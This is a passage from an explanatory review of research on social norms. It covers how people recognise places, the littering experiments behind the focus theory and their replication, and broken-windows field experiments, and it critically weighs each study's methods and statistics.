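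People in different countries gave these objections different weight. Societies that put care and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall and more relaxed about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. A single tightness score can't show that a society is stricter about some kinds of behaviour and more relaxed about others. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, which had tightness scores for 42 countries, found that people in tighter countries did not respond more strongly to appeals to norms.

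Norms also change, though slowly. In the 22 societies where Eriksson and colleagues could compare their main sample with ratings from the early 2000s, crying had become more acceptable in every one, by about half a point on a six-point scale, but flirting had become more acceptable in only four.

The 90-society survey used convenience samples, with many students and an average age of 27, so it may understate differences between groups such as villagers and city dwellers. Its grid of 150 combinations is also coarse. It includes talking at the workplace but not opening a colleague's closed door, so broad agreement on the grid is compatible with the differences over doors that Hall reported. Participants in all these studies also read the name of the situation, so they didn't have to recognise a place, such as a library, by looking at it.

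### Recognising the place

People recognise a kind of place very quickly. In *The Briefest of Glances* (2009), Michelle Greene and Aude Oliva flashed photographs of landscapes on a screen and found that people needed to see them for between 19 and 67 milliseconds to classify them correctly 75 per cent of the time. People needed less time to tell whether a scene was open, or whether they could walk through it, than to tell a lake from a mountain. They evidently didn't have to identify the objects one by one, although a landscape is probably easier to take in than a cluttered office.

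In *Visual Scenes Are Categorized by Function* (2016), Greene and colleagues studied what makes two scenes count as the same kind of place. They collected about five million judgments of whether two photographs belonged to the same category. They also had people mark which activities, taken from a national survey of how Americans spend their time, could be done in each scene. People tended to group together kinds of place that allowed similar activities, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was weaker for similarity in the objects present (0.33) and in visual features extracted by an artificial neural network (0.39).

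A bookshop and a library are both full of shelves and books, so sorting places by the objects in them would put the two close together, even though people buy books in one and borrow them in the other. If people instead sort places by what one does there, recognising a place helps bring its norms to mind, since most norms concern how to do those things.

The result is weakened by the fact that the people who marked the activities could see the photographs. Somebody who marks "cooking" for a kitchen has probably recognised the kitchen first. People may therefore recognise a place by its appearance and then remember what it is for. A 2018 follow-up by Iris Groen, Greene and others fits this explanation. Possible activities again helped to predict which scenes people judged to be similar, but activity in the brain areas that respond to scenes followed the neural network's visual features instead.

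### When the kind of place is a poor guide

Even when an agent labels a setting correctly, the norms can still depend on who is acting and what they are doing. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, collected about 155,000 norms for use in AI systems. They gave American annotators a setting and a behaviour and asked when that behaviour would be expected, acceptable or unexpected. A customer in a café may drink coffee, but the barista on duty may not. A patient may spit in the dentist's chair, but not while checking in at the desk, and the dentist may not spit at all. Other entries depend on the time of day, the crowd or the country. Independent raters judged only about half of the annotations they checked to be fully correct, partly because people know different customs. One annotator said it was normal for Cambodians to honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, while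 another who didn't know the tradition marked it as unexpected.

When a place has several uses, people can recognise it correctly and still think of the wrong norm, as with the reading room that hosts a chess club. When a church holds a concert, the pews, altar and windows suggest a service, where applause would be odd in many congregations, so people often hesitate and look around before they clap after the first piece.

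Unusual hours can have the same effect. A phone chat that is acceptable on an afternoon coach would be rude at three in the morning, when the lights are off and the other passengers are asleep. The grid has one column for "on a bus", and raters presumably imagine an ordinary daytime bus.

Visitors who realise they don't know a type of place can hang back and watch, or ask. It is worse if they mistake it for a familiar type, because then they think they already know how to behave and see no reason to hesitate. For example, a tourist who sees the water, tiles and changing rooms of a Japanese bathhouse might take it for a swimming pool and get straight in wearing his trunks, although bathers there are supposed to undress completely and wash first.

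## What litter tells people: traces and the norm against littering

A row of shoes inside the entrance to an unfamiliar bathhouse suggests to a tourist that people take theirs off there. Much of what psychologists know about how the traces people leave affect others' behaviour comes from studies of litter, which researchers can easily scatter, clear away and count. The descriptive and injunctive norms also conflict on a littered street, so researchers can see which of the two a passer-by follows.

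Krauss, Freedman and Whitcup (1978), in *Field and Laboratory Studies of Littering*, watched 1,765 people at nine places in and around New York and found more littering where more litter already lay. A street where many people litter will be dirty for that reason, so this finding doesn't show that litter causes littering. The team therefore varied the amount of litter in two laboratory experiments, one with 60 students and one with 35 others. In both, students littered more when there was litter around them.

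Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren proposed the focus theory of normative conduct in 1990 to explain when and why this happens. According to the theory, a norm affects what people do mainly while they are paying attention to it. Neither the descriptive norm nor the injunctive norm will have much influence on someone who is thinking about dinner as she walks to her car. A trace can direct her attention to either one. Scattered wrappers suggest that people litter there, while wrappers swept into a pile suggest that somebody disapproved of the litter.

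### A handbill in a parking garage

In their first experiment, Cialdini and colleagues observed 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital's multi-storey car park. Each driver found a large handbill about road safety under the windscreen wiper, partly blocking the view. There were no bins, so drivers had to take the handbill into the car or drop it on the ground, and a hidden observer noted which they did. Every two hours, the researchers switched between a clean floor and one they had covered with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette ends and paper cups.

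On the way from the lift, each driver met a stranger of student age who was working for the researchers. The stranger either walked past or dropped an identical handbill a few metres in front of the driver. When the stranger walked past, 32 per cent of drivers littered in the dirty garage and 14 per cent in the clean one. When the stranger dropped the handbill, 54 per cent littered in the dirty garage and 6 per cent in the clean one.

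If drivers had simply copied the stranger, littering would have increased in both garages. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that the falling handbill made drivers look at the floor, where they saw either that everybody littered or that hardly anyone did. The difference in littering between the two garages was significantly larger when the stranger littered, but the change within each garage was not statistically significant on its own. The main evidence against copying is the fall from 14 to 6 per cent in the clean garage, where so few people littered to begin with that the researchers would have needed a much larger sample to detect a decrease.

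The comparison also has a small flaw. The researchers excluded the 7 per cent of drivers who hadn't noticed the stranger drop the handbill, but they could not exclude equally inattentive drivers from the group the stranger merely passed.

### Why one piece of litter should be better than none

If someone who litters on a clean floor discourages others from littering only by drawing their attention to the floor, a conspicuous piece of litter should have the same effect after the litterer has gone. People rarely notice that a floor is clean. A single wrapper catches their eye, and they then see that everyone but one person has kept the floor clean. As litter accumulates, it still attracts attention, but it suggests that littering is normal.

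Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 per cent of people litter when they aren't thinking about the state of the floor.

| Floor | People who notice its state | Littering among those who notice | Littering among the rest | Littering overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10% | 5% | 20% | 18.5% |
| One piece of litter | 60% | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Covered in litter | 70% | 50% | 20% | 41% |

The first two rows differ only in the share of people who notice. As litter builds up, littering would dip and then climb. Someone who copies others, or who thinks that one more wrapper does less harm in a dirty place, would instead be expected to litter more as soon as the first piece appears.

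Cialdini and colleagues tested this on 358 evening visitors to an amusement park. A helper gave each visitor a handbill about that night's show just before they turned a corner onto a path about 55 metres long, which had no bins and no exits except at its ends. The path had 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 of the same handbills lying on it. Eighteen per cent of visitors littered when the path was clean, 10 per cent when it had one handbill, and about 40 per cent when it had eight or sixteen. The overall results fitted the tick shape, but the dip was again not significant. With about sixty people in each condition, the dip was a difference of roughly eleven litterers against six, and the steady rise after it could have produced most of the fit.

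The researchers therefore ran a larger test with a more conspicuous object, in a women's hall of residence where 484 students found a flier in their mailboxes. The floor in front of the mailboxes was clean, had only the hollowed-out end of a watermelon on it, or had many kinds of litter including the watermelon. The share of students who littered was 10.7 per cent with the clean floor, 3.6 per cent with only the watermelon end and 26.7 per cent with many kinds of litter. This time the dip was significant, though the counts were small: about 16 of 149 students littered on the clean floor and 7 of 193 with only the watermelon end.

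The sample was small and came from one building, and a watermelon rind in front of the mailboxes is an odd piece of litter. Students may have thought that leaving it there was disgraceful and so been reminded of the injunctive norm against littering. Cialdini and colleagues acknowledged that a single piece of litter might have this effect, but they did not measure what the students were thinking.

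They also advised against deliberately leaving a piece of litter. They reasoned that a spotless place stays nearly clean the longest, because people take a long time to drop the first piece and even longer to drop the second. After that, littering becomes steadily more likely, so they recommended frequent and thorough cleaning.

### Litter that somebody seems to have swept

The idea for the next experiment came from a windy day during the garage study, when the scattered litter blew into a neat line against a wall. Almost nobody littered that day after seeing the stranger drop a handbill, although on earlier days most people in the same condition had. The researchers guessed that drivers thought someone had swept the litter into a line. If so, the drivers' conclusion was reasonable but wrong, and no observer, human or machine, could have told from the litter alone whether a cleaner or the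 wind had put it there.

To test the guess, the team returned to a hospital garage and observed 127 visitors. Some found litter all over the floor, while others found it swept into three large piles. When the stranger walked past without littering, the piles hardly mattered. 29 per cent of visitors littered when the litter had been swept up and 33 per cent when it had not. When the stranger dropped a handbill, 18 per cent littered when the litter had been swept up and 45 per cent when it had not.

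The piles showed as much past littering as the covered floor did, but they also suggested that somebody objected to it. This seems to have influenced people only after the stranger drew their attention to the floor. A cleaner's work may therefore do little to discourage littering by people who are thinking about something else.

Onlookers may instead have kept their handbills because they didn't want to resemble the litterer, since a person who drops rubbish beside freshly swept piles looks especially inconsiderate. Cialdini and colleagues raised this objection themselves and noted that it also applied to the litterer in the clean garage. Their fifth experiment therefore used printed messages instead of a litterer, and people littered least when the handbill asked them not to litter.

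### A stranger who picks up a bag

*The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren, 1993) compared reminders of the two norms. As 173 library visitors walked back to their cars, each passed a stranger who dropped a fast-food bag, picked one up from the ground, or did neither. The researchers intended the dropped bag to draw attention to what people did in that car park, and picking one up to signal disapproval of littering. The table gives the share of visitors in each group who then littered a handbill left on their windscreen.

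| Car park | Stranger walked past | Stranger dropped a bag | Stranger picked up a bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Littered | 38% | 30% | 4% |

Seeing the stranger pick up the bag reduced littering in both car parks. This result has the most practical use, because reminding people what others do can help only in places that are already clean. In a dirty place, people need a reason not to litter as earlier visitors did.

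Two other figures in the table fit the theory less well. When the stranger just walked past, library visitors littered equally often in the clean and the littered car park, whereas in the hospital garage the state of the floor made a clear difference even without a litterer. With about thirty people in each condition, this discrepancy may be due to chance. Alternatively, the library visitors may not have looked at the ground. That would be consistent with the theory, but the theory doesn't explain why drivers at the hospital did look.

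The dropped bag also failed to increase littering in the dirty car park. Reno and colleagues suggested that a paper bag was too unlike a handbill to show visitors what to do with their handbills. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the original argument that a litterer matters because he makes people look around them, since a bag should do that as well as a handbill. The bag also seems to have worked well enough in the clean car park, and a watermelon rind had influenced what students did with fliers in the hall of residence.

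A second experiment, with 137 library visitors, tested whether a reminder of disapproval still affects people once they move to another place. Some saw the stranger pick up the bag in the car park, and others saw it on a garden path behind a brick wall. Of those who saw this, 6.7 per cent littered, compared with 22 per cent of those whom the stranger simply passed. Where they had seen it made no detectable difference. A third experiment added a reminder of what other people do, and the effect of that reminder was much less general. Reno and colleagues had expected this, because a clean path is evidence of how people treat that path, while disapproval of littering applies almost everywhere.

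But the walk from the path to the car was short, so the experiments can't show how long the effect lasts. They are also better evidence about people than about traces, because onlookers saw a stranger pick up a bag and could have been copying the stranger's tidiness without thinking about disapproval. Of the experiments described here, only the one with the swept piles used a trace to convey disapproval.

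In 2000 Cialdini and colleagues reported three further experiments with 552 adults. Participants followed the norm against littering only when something had focused their attention on it, and their own commitment to the norm affected their behaviour only then. These results are good evidence that attention matters, but the evidence so far comes from one group of researchers.

### The single piece of litter, thirty years later

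Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021) repeated the littering experiments and added an online one in *Replicating the focus theory of normative conduct*. People littered less in clean places than in littered ones, as Cialdini and colleagues had originally found, but a single piece of litter had the opposite effect from the one in the original work. Verdugo-Lauterio, Degollado-Cohen and colleagues interpret this in their textbook chapter *Social Norms* as meaning that even one piece can lead people to break the norm.

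The online experiment examined whether one piece of litter makes people think of the norm, a step the 1990 studies had not measured. *Replication of Cialdini et al., 1990, Study 3* (Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Participants would see photographs of an amusement park, a student dormitory, a parking garage and a supermarket, with no litter, one piece or a lot, and then rate how much each place made them think of five norms, including those against littering, stealing and playing loud music.

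In a reply, Cialdini and Jacobson (2021) argue that the new results on littering fit poorly with much other research on norms, and even with the team's own study of the psychological process. They suggest that the new experiments put people in a state of high arousal, which narrowed what they perceived and considered. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The experiments from 2000 also used physical arousal as one way to focus people on the norm, so arousal could explain either outcome unless researchers say beforehand what people's attention will narrow to.

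A simpler explanation is that people noticed the single piece of litter and drew a different conclusion from it. In the invented table above, 5 per cent of those who notice one piece drop their own. If they instead took it as a sign that people litter there, and 30 per cent of them littered too, overall littering would rise to 26 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent on the clean floor. Attention would still be working as the theory describes. But the theory would then be compatible with both a fall and a rise in littering, so it can't predict either unless it also specifies how people will interpret a single piece of litter.

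Dear-Ferguson (2025) examined that interpretation in a dissertation with three online studies. Participants in the first watched videos of a post office, a parking garage, a park and a supermarket. They found litter more noticeable when there was one piece or many than when there was none, which supports the idea that people pay little attention to a clean floor. They also expected more disapproval for littering where there was one piece than where there was a lot. The abstract is inconsistent about the most important point, which is how common littering seems where there is one piece of litter. It first groups these places with the clean ones, where littering seems less common, but later groups them with the fully littered ones. Participants who watch a video also know they are in a study and have nothing in their hands to throw away.

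The failed replication casts doubt on the theory's most distinctive prediction, and the single-piece effect can no longer be considered established. It casts less doubt on the idea that people treat the state of a place as evidence about what others do there, since people again littered less in clean places. It also doesn't undermine the claim about disapproval, because the experiments with the swept piles and the stranger who picked up the bag didn't depend on a single piece of litter. Independent researchers would need to repeat those experiments too before anyone could rely on the exact figures.

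### Why people litter less in clean places

The result that held up is a same-norm effect, in which seeing a norm broken makes people break that norm more often. It does not establish whether litter also encourages people to break other norms, such as the one against theft. Even the effect of litter on littering could have causes that have little to do with norms.

Convenience might explain why people litter less in clean places, since clean streets may well have more bins. Finnie (1973), in *Field Experiments in Litter Control*, found that bins reduced littering by about 15 per cent along city streets and nearly 30 per cent along highways. A survey of ordinary streets could therefore mistake the effect of bins for an effect of cleanliness. The experiments in the garage, the park and the hall of residence avoid this problem because none of the places had a bin within reach, whether the floor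 was clean or littered. Convenience still affects how much people litter overall. Nearly all the visitors who carried their handbill to the end of the amusement park path dropped it in one of the bins round the corner.

Imitation is harder to exclude. In the clean garage and the clean library car park, people littered less after seeing the stranger litter, which counts against the simplest version of imitation, in which people do whatever they have just seen one person do. But the new results for a single piece of litter are what imitation would predict. Another version of imitation hardly differs from following a descriptive norm. Someone who sees fifty wrappers, concludes that fifty people dropped them and does the same is copying others, and the theory itself holds that people copy what most others do because it seems sensible. An experiment that changes only the amount of litter can't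 distinguish this kind of imitation from following a descriptive norm.

People may also litter more in a filthy place because they think one more wrapper does little harm there. Cialdini and colleagues thought they had ruled this out, because people in their experiments littered less after a stranger had spoiled a clean floor. If people were judging the damage, they should have littered more, since a second handbill does less damage than the first. This argument relied partly on the single-piece effect, so the replication weakens it. The swept piles don't help much either, because the floor between them was clean. A handbill dropped there would have been more of an eyesore than one dropped among scattered rubbish, so people worried about the damage would also have littered less after the sweeping.

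The best remaining evidence against the harm explanation is that littering fell from 38 to 4 per cent when the stranger picked up the bag. Removing one bag from a heavily littered car park barely changes how much harm another handbill does, so something other than harm can reduce littering. Harm may still play a part in the difference between clean and dirty places.

Fear of criticism might also help explain why people litter less in clean places. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Berger and Hevenstone in which a researcher tossed an empty bottle near a bin, but not into it, in front of commuters. Somebody challenged the litterer in nearly 8 per cent of cases in clean places and in under 3 per cent in littered ones. People who have learned this from experience would have reason to be more careful in clean places. Injunctive norms work partly through the prospect of blame, so this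 explanation complements the focus theory more than it competes with it. In the garage, though, drivers had no obvious audience by the time they reached their cars.

Disgust matters more at rubbish collection points. For three weeks, researchers and a housing company in Gothenburg had two waste stations cleaned extra carefully every day and left eight others as they were. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Disgust may contribute to improper waste disposal*, littering clearly decreased at the two cleaned stations. Residents who don't want to touch a filthy container may leave their bags beside it, regardless of what they think their neighbours do. Disgust is a poor explanation for what happened in the garage, because a driver holding a clean sheet of paper has nothing unpleasant to touch.

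Asking people why they litter may not reveal how much others' behaviour influences them. In all four places in Dear-Ferguson's first study, participants failed to recognise how much their intention to litter depended on what they thought others did. In the third study, participants failed to recognise this at a lake and on a hiking trail, but not in built surroundings.

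## Whether disorder spreads from one norm to another

People litter more in places where others have already littered. According to the broken-windows theory, such disorder also leads people to break other rules, and eventually leads to serious crime. James Q. Wilson and George Kelling, who proposed the theory in The Atlantic in 1982, wrote that "one unrepaired broken window is a signal that no one cares", and that people can therefore break more windows without consequence.

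Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, distinguishes two routes from disorder to crime in this theory. In the direct route, a potential offender sees broken windows and concludes that nobody will stop him or call the police. In the indirect route, disorder frightens the residents, who go out less, avoid strangers and leave trouble for others to deal with, until after some years they have actually lost control of their streets. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can test only the direct route.

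The effects of disorder could also vary widely in seriousness. Litter may lead to more littering, which is a same-norm effect. It may lead people to trespass or pocket a small sum of money, which is a cross-norm effect, in which seeing one norm broken makes people break a different norm more often. Or it may lead to robbery and murder. Evidence that disorder increases littering doesn't establish whether it increases robbery.

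In the mid-1990s New York acted on the theory by removing graffiti, sweeping the streets and clearing up after vandals. Petty crime fell, and cities in several other countries adopted the same approach. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, pointed out that there was little evidence the campaign had caused the fall, and that research on the theory had found only correlations. A run-down area may have more crime because disorder encourages it, because crime creates disorder, or because something else causes both. Lanfear describes a study by Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush, who filmed city streets and used a survey to measure how well neighbours could keep order among themselves. After accounting for this ability, they found no direct link between disorder and crime, except for robbery.

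### Six experiments in Groningen

Keizer and colleagues avoided the problem by creating the disorder themselves. In six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen, they compared an orderly version of a place with one where people appeared to have broken a norm. A hidden observer counted how many passers-by then broke a different norm.

| Setting | Disorder | Violation counted | People (orderly, disorderly) | Orderly | Disorderly |
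|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alley with parked bicycles | Graffiti on the walls | Littering a flyer | 77, 77 | 33% | 69% |
| Closed entrance to a car park | Bicycles locked to the fence | Trespassing through a gap in the fence | 44, 49 | 27% | 82% |
| Parking garage by a supermarket | Four unreturned shopping carts | Littering a flyer | 60, 60 | 30% | 58% |
| Bicycle shed near a station | Sound of illegal fireworks | Littering a flyer | 50, 46 | 52% | 80% |
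| Mailbox | Graffiti on the mailbox | Stealing an envelope with a €5 note | 71, 60 | 13% | 27% |
| Mailbox | Litter on the ground | Stealing an envelope with a €5 note | 71, 72 | 13% | 25% |

The littering experiments resembled the handbill experiments in American car parks, except that the flyer came from a nonexistent sportswear shop and was sometimes attached to a bicycle's handlebars. The alley had no bins, and hanging the flyer on someone else's bicycle also counted as littering.

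At the car park, the team put up a temporary fence but left a gap of about half a metre. One police notice on the fence prohibited locking bicycles to it, and another told people to walk 200 metres to a different entrance. In the orderly version, four bicycles stood a metre in front of the fence, and in the disorderly version the team locked them to it. At the mailbox, the envelope stuck out of the slot, and passers-by could see the banknote through the envelope's window.

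The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that Wilson thought the experiments bolstered his hypothesis. They support a cross-norm effect for minor violations. But the worst offence anyone could commit in them was stealing five euros, so they did not test whether disorder leads to serious crime.

Even for petty theft, the evidence is weak. The percentages correspond to about 9 thefts from the clean mailbox, 16 from the one with graffiti and 18 from the one with litter around it, and both comparisons use the same 9 thefts as their baseline. For litter, the paper reports a p-value of 0.047, below the 0.05 threshold, but its chi-squared statistic of 3.545 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. If one more person had stolen from the clean mailbox, the comparison with graffiti would also have missed the threshold. The differences in littering and trespassing are much too large for chance to be a likely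 explanation.

### Weaker goals or a lower risk of rebuke

Copying can explain why graffiti leads to more graffiti, but not why it leads a cyclist to drop a flyer. Keizer and colleagues therefore went beyond the focus theory, which concerns how people respond to norms they are paying attention to. They proposed that people want to behave appropriately, to feel good right now, and to protect or increase what they own, and that these three goals often conflict. When people see that others have behaved inappropriately, their own wish to behave appropriately weakens and the other two goals gain influence. The cyclist drops the flyer because carrying it is a nuisance, and the passer-by takes the envelope because there is money in it.

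If this is right, it should hardly matter who made the rule, as long as people consider it legitimate. The experiments therefore included a police order and a supermarket's request to return its carts, as well as general social norms.

The older explanation is that disorder signals a low risk of punishment. Keizer and colleagues rejected it because the Groningen police generally tolerate littering but not theft. Litter around a mailbox is therefore no evidence that thieves go unpunished.

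Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, defend a version of the older explanation that largely avoids this objection. They mainly consider punishment by other people, such as a rebuke from a neighbour. Someone who sees rubbish can infer that nobody stopped the people who left it, and may expect that nobody will object to other misconduct either. Keuschnigg and Wolbring argue that people rely on such rough guesses only when little is at stake. Someone who could gain or lose a lot has reason to consider the real risk more carefully.

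Keuschnigg and Wolbring tested this in three field experiments in Munich. The first, at the bicycle parking areas of two student residences, tested whether litter leads to more littering. When the areas were clean, 35 per cent of students littered a flyer left on their handlebars. A week later, after the researchers added rubbish bags, bottles and cardboard boxes, 54 per cent did. The researchers acknowledge that the clean condition came first at both residences, so some students may have littered because they were annoyed to find a second flyer.

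In the second experiment, at pedestrian lights, 45 per cent of people crossed on red when other pedestrians did so in front of them, compared with 18 per cent otherwise. Those who followed were responding to people rather than to physical traces. The team also placed a rubbish bag, a box and a bottle beside the lights. This litter had no significant effect of its own on jaywalking, so the experiment did not find that litter led people to break a different norm.

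In the third experiment, the team left a stamped letter with a visible banknote on the ground in front of a mailbox. In the disorderly condition, they also attached two wrecked bicycles to a nearby railing. Among 540 passers-by, theft rose from 13.3 to 20.4 per cent with the bicycles present. The increase was largest when the letter contained 5 euros, from 10.0 to 21.1 per cent, but the bicycles made no difference when it contained 100 euros.

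Keuschnigg and Wolbring expected the 100 euro result, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. People may have suspected a trap on seeing so much money on the pavement. A large sum may also tempt people so strongly that their concern for appropriate behaviour matters little, which would fit the goal-based explanation equally well.

Whether passers-by posted the letter is a better test. The share who put it in the mailbox fell from 19.3 to 11.9 per cent when the wrecked bicycles were there. The drop is hard to explain by the risk of punishment, because people rarely get into trouble for walking past a lost letter.

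Keuschnigg and Wolbring also expected disorder to have more effect where neighbours know and trust one another, since people there don't expect to see it. Littering rose more in the closer-knit student residence (by 24 points, compared with 16 in the other), but theft rose more in the district with weaker ties (by 10 points, compared with 4 in the other). They attributed the reversal to the higher stakes of theft, but only after seeing the results. The experiments compared just two to four locations, so the apparent influence of social ties could easily come from other differences between the locations.

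### Objections to the Groningen studies

In *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics*, Wicherts and Bakker (2014) list seven kinds of problem with the Groningen research. They call the studies quasi-experiments because the researchers didn't assign people to conditions at random. The first problem is confounding. If a wall has graffiti on some days and not on others, anything else that differs between those days could also explain why people litter more. Keizer and colleagues tried to keep the weather and the time of day the same, but they couldn't keep everything the same.

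Three further objections concern the counting. An observer can see whether an alley's walls have graffiti, and one who expects more littering there may count doubtful cases as littering. A written scoring protocol would reduce this bias by settling in advance how to score such cases, for instance when a cyclist tucks a flyer into a stranger's basket. Wicherts and Bakker object that the studies lacked such protocols and that the team did not establish whether two observers would have scored the same people in the same way.

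The remaining three objections are statistical, and each means that false positives are more likely than the reported p-values indicate. Standard tests assume that each passer-by acts independently, but a cyclist who has just watched somebody drop a flyer does not. Sequential testing means checking the results during data collection to decide whether to continue. If there is no real effect, a researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level five times, at equal intervals, will still find one about 14 per cent of the time. Multiple testing creates a similar problem, because each additional comparison is another chance of a false positive.

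The statistical objections most weaken the theft results, which barely reached significance. Those objections can hardly account for the rise in trespassing from 27 to 82 per cent. If that result is wrong, a confounding factor or biased counting is more likely to be the cause.

In their reply, *Doing field studies* (2014), Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg accepted that field studies limit randomisation and control, but stressed that such studies show how people behave in real surroundings. They recommended building up evidence through "inclusive replications", which combine exact repetitions with tests in other places and by other methods. This is a sensible way to find out whether the effect exists, but later studies cannot correct the data from 2008.

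### Larger tests

The six Groningen experiments had 666 participants in total. Volker (2017), in *Revisiting Broken Windows*, repeated and extended the team's work with 12,528 people in 84 field experiments across 33 neighbourhoods. Disorder had a smaller absolute effect than in the original studies, and the effect varied by neighbourhood and individual. Effects often shrink when researchers repeat small studies on a large scale. A small study can detect an effect only if it looks large, so small studies that report a significant result tend to exaggerate the effect.

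Lanfear's experiment focused on theft. Over four summers, observers in Seattle watched 2,786 people pass a stamped envelope lying on the pavement near a mailbox, with a five-dollar bill visible. In the orderly condition, the team cleared away litter and put up a board advertising a yard sale. In the disorderly condition, they scattered local litter and covered the board with graffiti. The experiment covered 13 parts of the city that differed in poverty and in how readily neighbours said they would step in if there was trouble.

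In the orderly condition, 1.6 per cent of passers-by stole the letter, compared with 1.8 per cent in the disorderly condition. This is the best evidence against the claim that litter and graffiti double the rate of petty theft, but it is less decisive than the number of participants suggests, because only 47 people stole anything. Lanfear's estimates imply that disorder multiplied the odds of theft by about 1.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 1.9. The data are therefore compatible with a 50 per cent increase in the odds, though a doubling falls just outside the interval.

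Lanfear allows that the Groningen result may be correct for Groningen. Seattle has far more property crime, so people there may infer less from a little graffiti. The Dutch envelope also hung from the mailbox, whereas the Seattle one lay on the ground. But if such a small change could remove the effect, mailbox experiments would be a poor guide to crime in general. Lanfear's team ran extra trials with the envelope on the mailbox and didn't find that more people took or posted it.

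Daniel O'Brien and colleagues published two reviews of the wider research in 2019. According to Northeastern University (2019), the reviews found that disorder in a neighbourhood does not cause people to break the law, think worse of the area or behave in more dangerous and unhealthy ways. O'Brien concluded that the evidence for the theory "does not stand, in terms of how disorder impacts individuals". The reviews cover the effects of disorder in people's neighbourhoods, whereas the Groningen experiments measured what people did seconds after seeing it. Disorder could therefore briefly affect what somebody does with a flyer without leading to more crime.

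### Similar norms and dissimilar ones

If violations spread, they may not spread equally to every other norm. Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, tested this in a Berlin laboratory, where they could control which violation people saw. A first group of participants saw six dice on a screen, one marked with a cross. The rule was to report the number on the marked die, but participants were paid the number they reported in euros, so they could earn more by lying.

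Each of 278 participants saw the choice of one earlier participant, who had either told the truth or cheated. They then did one of three tasks. Some did the same dice task. Others had to say which half of a screen contained more dots, and often earned 50 cents for the wrong answer but only 10 for the right one. The rest had to walk a figure across the screen and wait at five red lights, although every second cost them 10 cents.

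A separate group rated how far each rule was from the rule about dice. They rated the rule about dots as closer than the rule about red lights, presumably because the dots rule, like the dice rule, concerned truthful reporting.

| Task | Rule-breaking after seeing an honest person | Rule-breaking after seeing a cheat | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice (same rule) | 64% | 84% | 20.6 |
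| Dots (similar rule) | 52% | 72% | 19.7 |
| Red lights (dissimilar rule) | 55% | 61% | 6, not significant |

The first two differences are each about 0.4 standard deviations. So the cheat's influence spread to the similar rule almost undiminished, but had little or no effect on the dissimilar one. However, each group had fewer than 50 people, and chance could account for part of the gap between 20 points and 6.

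Goerg and colleagues also expressed the weakening of norms in a formula. They assumed that a person chooses the action *x* with the highest value of

U(*x*) = βπ(*x*) + φN(*x*),

where π is the money the action earns, N is how appropriate other people rate it on a scale from 1 to 4, and β and φ are the weights that the person gives to money and to appropriateness. Suppose, as an invented example, that the marked die shows 1. Telling the truth earns €1 and has a rating of 4, while reporting a 6 earns €6 and has a rating of 1. With β = 1 and φ = 2, honesty is worth 1 + 8 = 9 and lying 6 + 2 = 8, so the person tells the truth. If seeing a cheat lowers φ to 1.5, honesty is worth 7 and lying 7.5, and the person lies.

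When Goerg and colleagues fitted the formula to participants' choices, those who had seen a cheat gave less weight to appropriateness. The drop was smaller when the tasks were less alike, and it wasn't significant for the red lights. This resembles Keizer and colleagues' idea of a weakened goal. The risk of punishment is a less convincing explanation here, because whoever paid the participants knew neither their names nor which task they had done. Participants could still have learned from the cheat that the experimenters let people get away with lying. Goerg and colleagues think this is less likely, but they can't entirely rule it out.

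In a further experiment, people saw someone cheat, then did the dice task themselves, and only afterwards faced the red lights. This time, those who had seen someone cheat crossed on red more often. The effect disappeared when the computer reported the die for them, so they could not lie. People may therefore break a quite different rule once they have broken the first one themselves, which would allow disorder to spread in steps.

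The team also hired people to catalogue books in a university library and gave some of them newspaper articles about celebrities who had evaded tax. Reading the articles raised the share who stole pens from their desks by 21 to 32 percentage points, but didn't affect how many books they catalogued. In an earlier survey, people considered the norm against stealing at work closer to the norm against tax evasion than the norm of working hard was.

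The Groningen results broadly fit this pattern. The largest increase, 55 points, was at the car park fence, where the two police notices hung 60 centimetres apart. A driver who saw bicycles locked beside one notice could easily conclude that people ignored both, so the two rules may have amounted to a single norm. Graffiti raised littering by 36 points, and both make a mess of public space. The smallest increases, 12 and 14 points, were for theft, which has little in common with litter or graffiti. But nobody asked people in Groningen how similar they found these norms, and theft started from a much lower rate, which left less room for large differences in percentage points.

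### Helping, and signs that people respect norms

The Groningen team later examined whether good conduct spreads in the same way. In *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2013) argued that a clean street is only a weak sign that people respect norms, because nobody sees them doing it. They expected seeing someone restore order to have a stronger effect.

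In one experiment, people turned into an alley and came upon a bicycle that had apparently fallen over. When bags of rubbish had been left in the alley against city rules, 6 per cent of people walking alone picked the bicycle up. When the alley was clean, 20 per cent did. That share rose to 34 per cent when people had also just seen a stranger drop an empty can and pick it up again.

In another experiment, someone holding a bicycle dropped a bag of oranges in front of 167 people walking alone. On a clean street, 40 per cent helped pick up the oranges. After seeing the stranger retrieve the can, 64 per cent helped, and after passing someone who was sweeping up other people's litter, 82 per cent did.

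These large effects come from one team, whose methods had the weaknesses that Wicherts and Bakker described, so other researchers would need to repeat the experiments before anyone relied on the figures. Picking up a can is also very similar to picking up an orange, so some people may have imitated what they had just seen. The strongest signs of respect came from people in the act of tidying, so the experiments can't show whether a swept street would have had the same effect after the sweeper had left.

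The comparison between clean and untidy places has better support, because three teams have used lost letters to measure helping. The 2013 Groningen paper includes a lost-letter experiment that used rubbish bags as the disorder.

| Experiment | Disorder | Posted the letter: orderly | Posted: disorderly | Stole it: orderly | Stole: disorderly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
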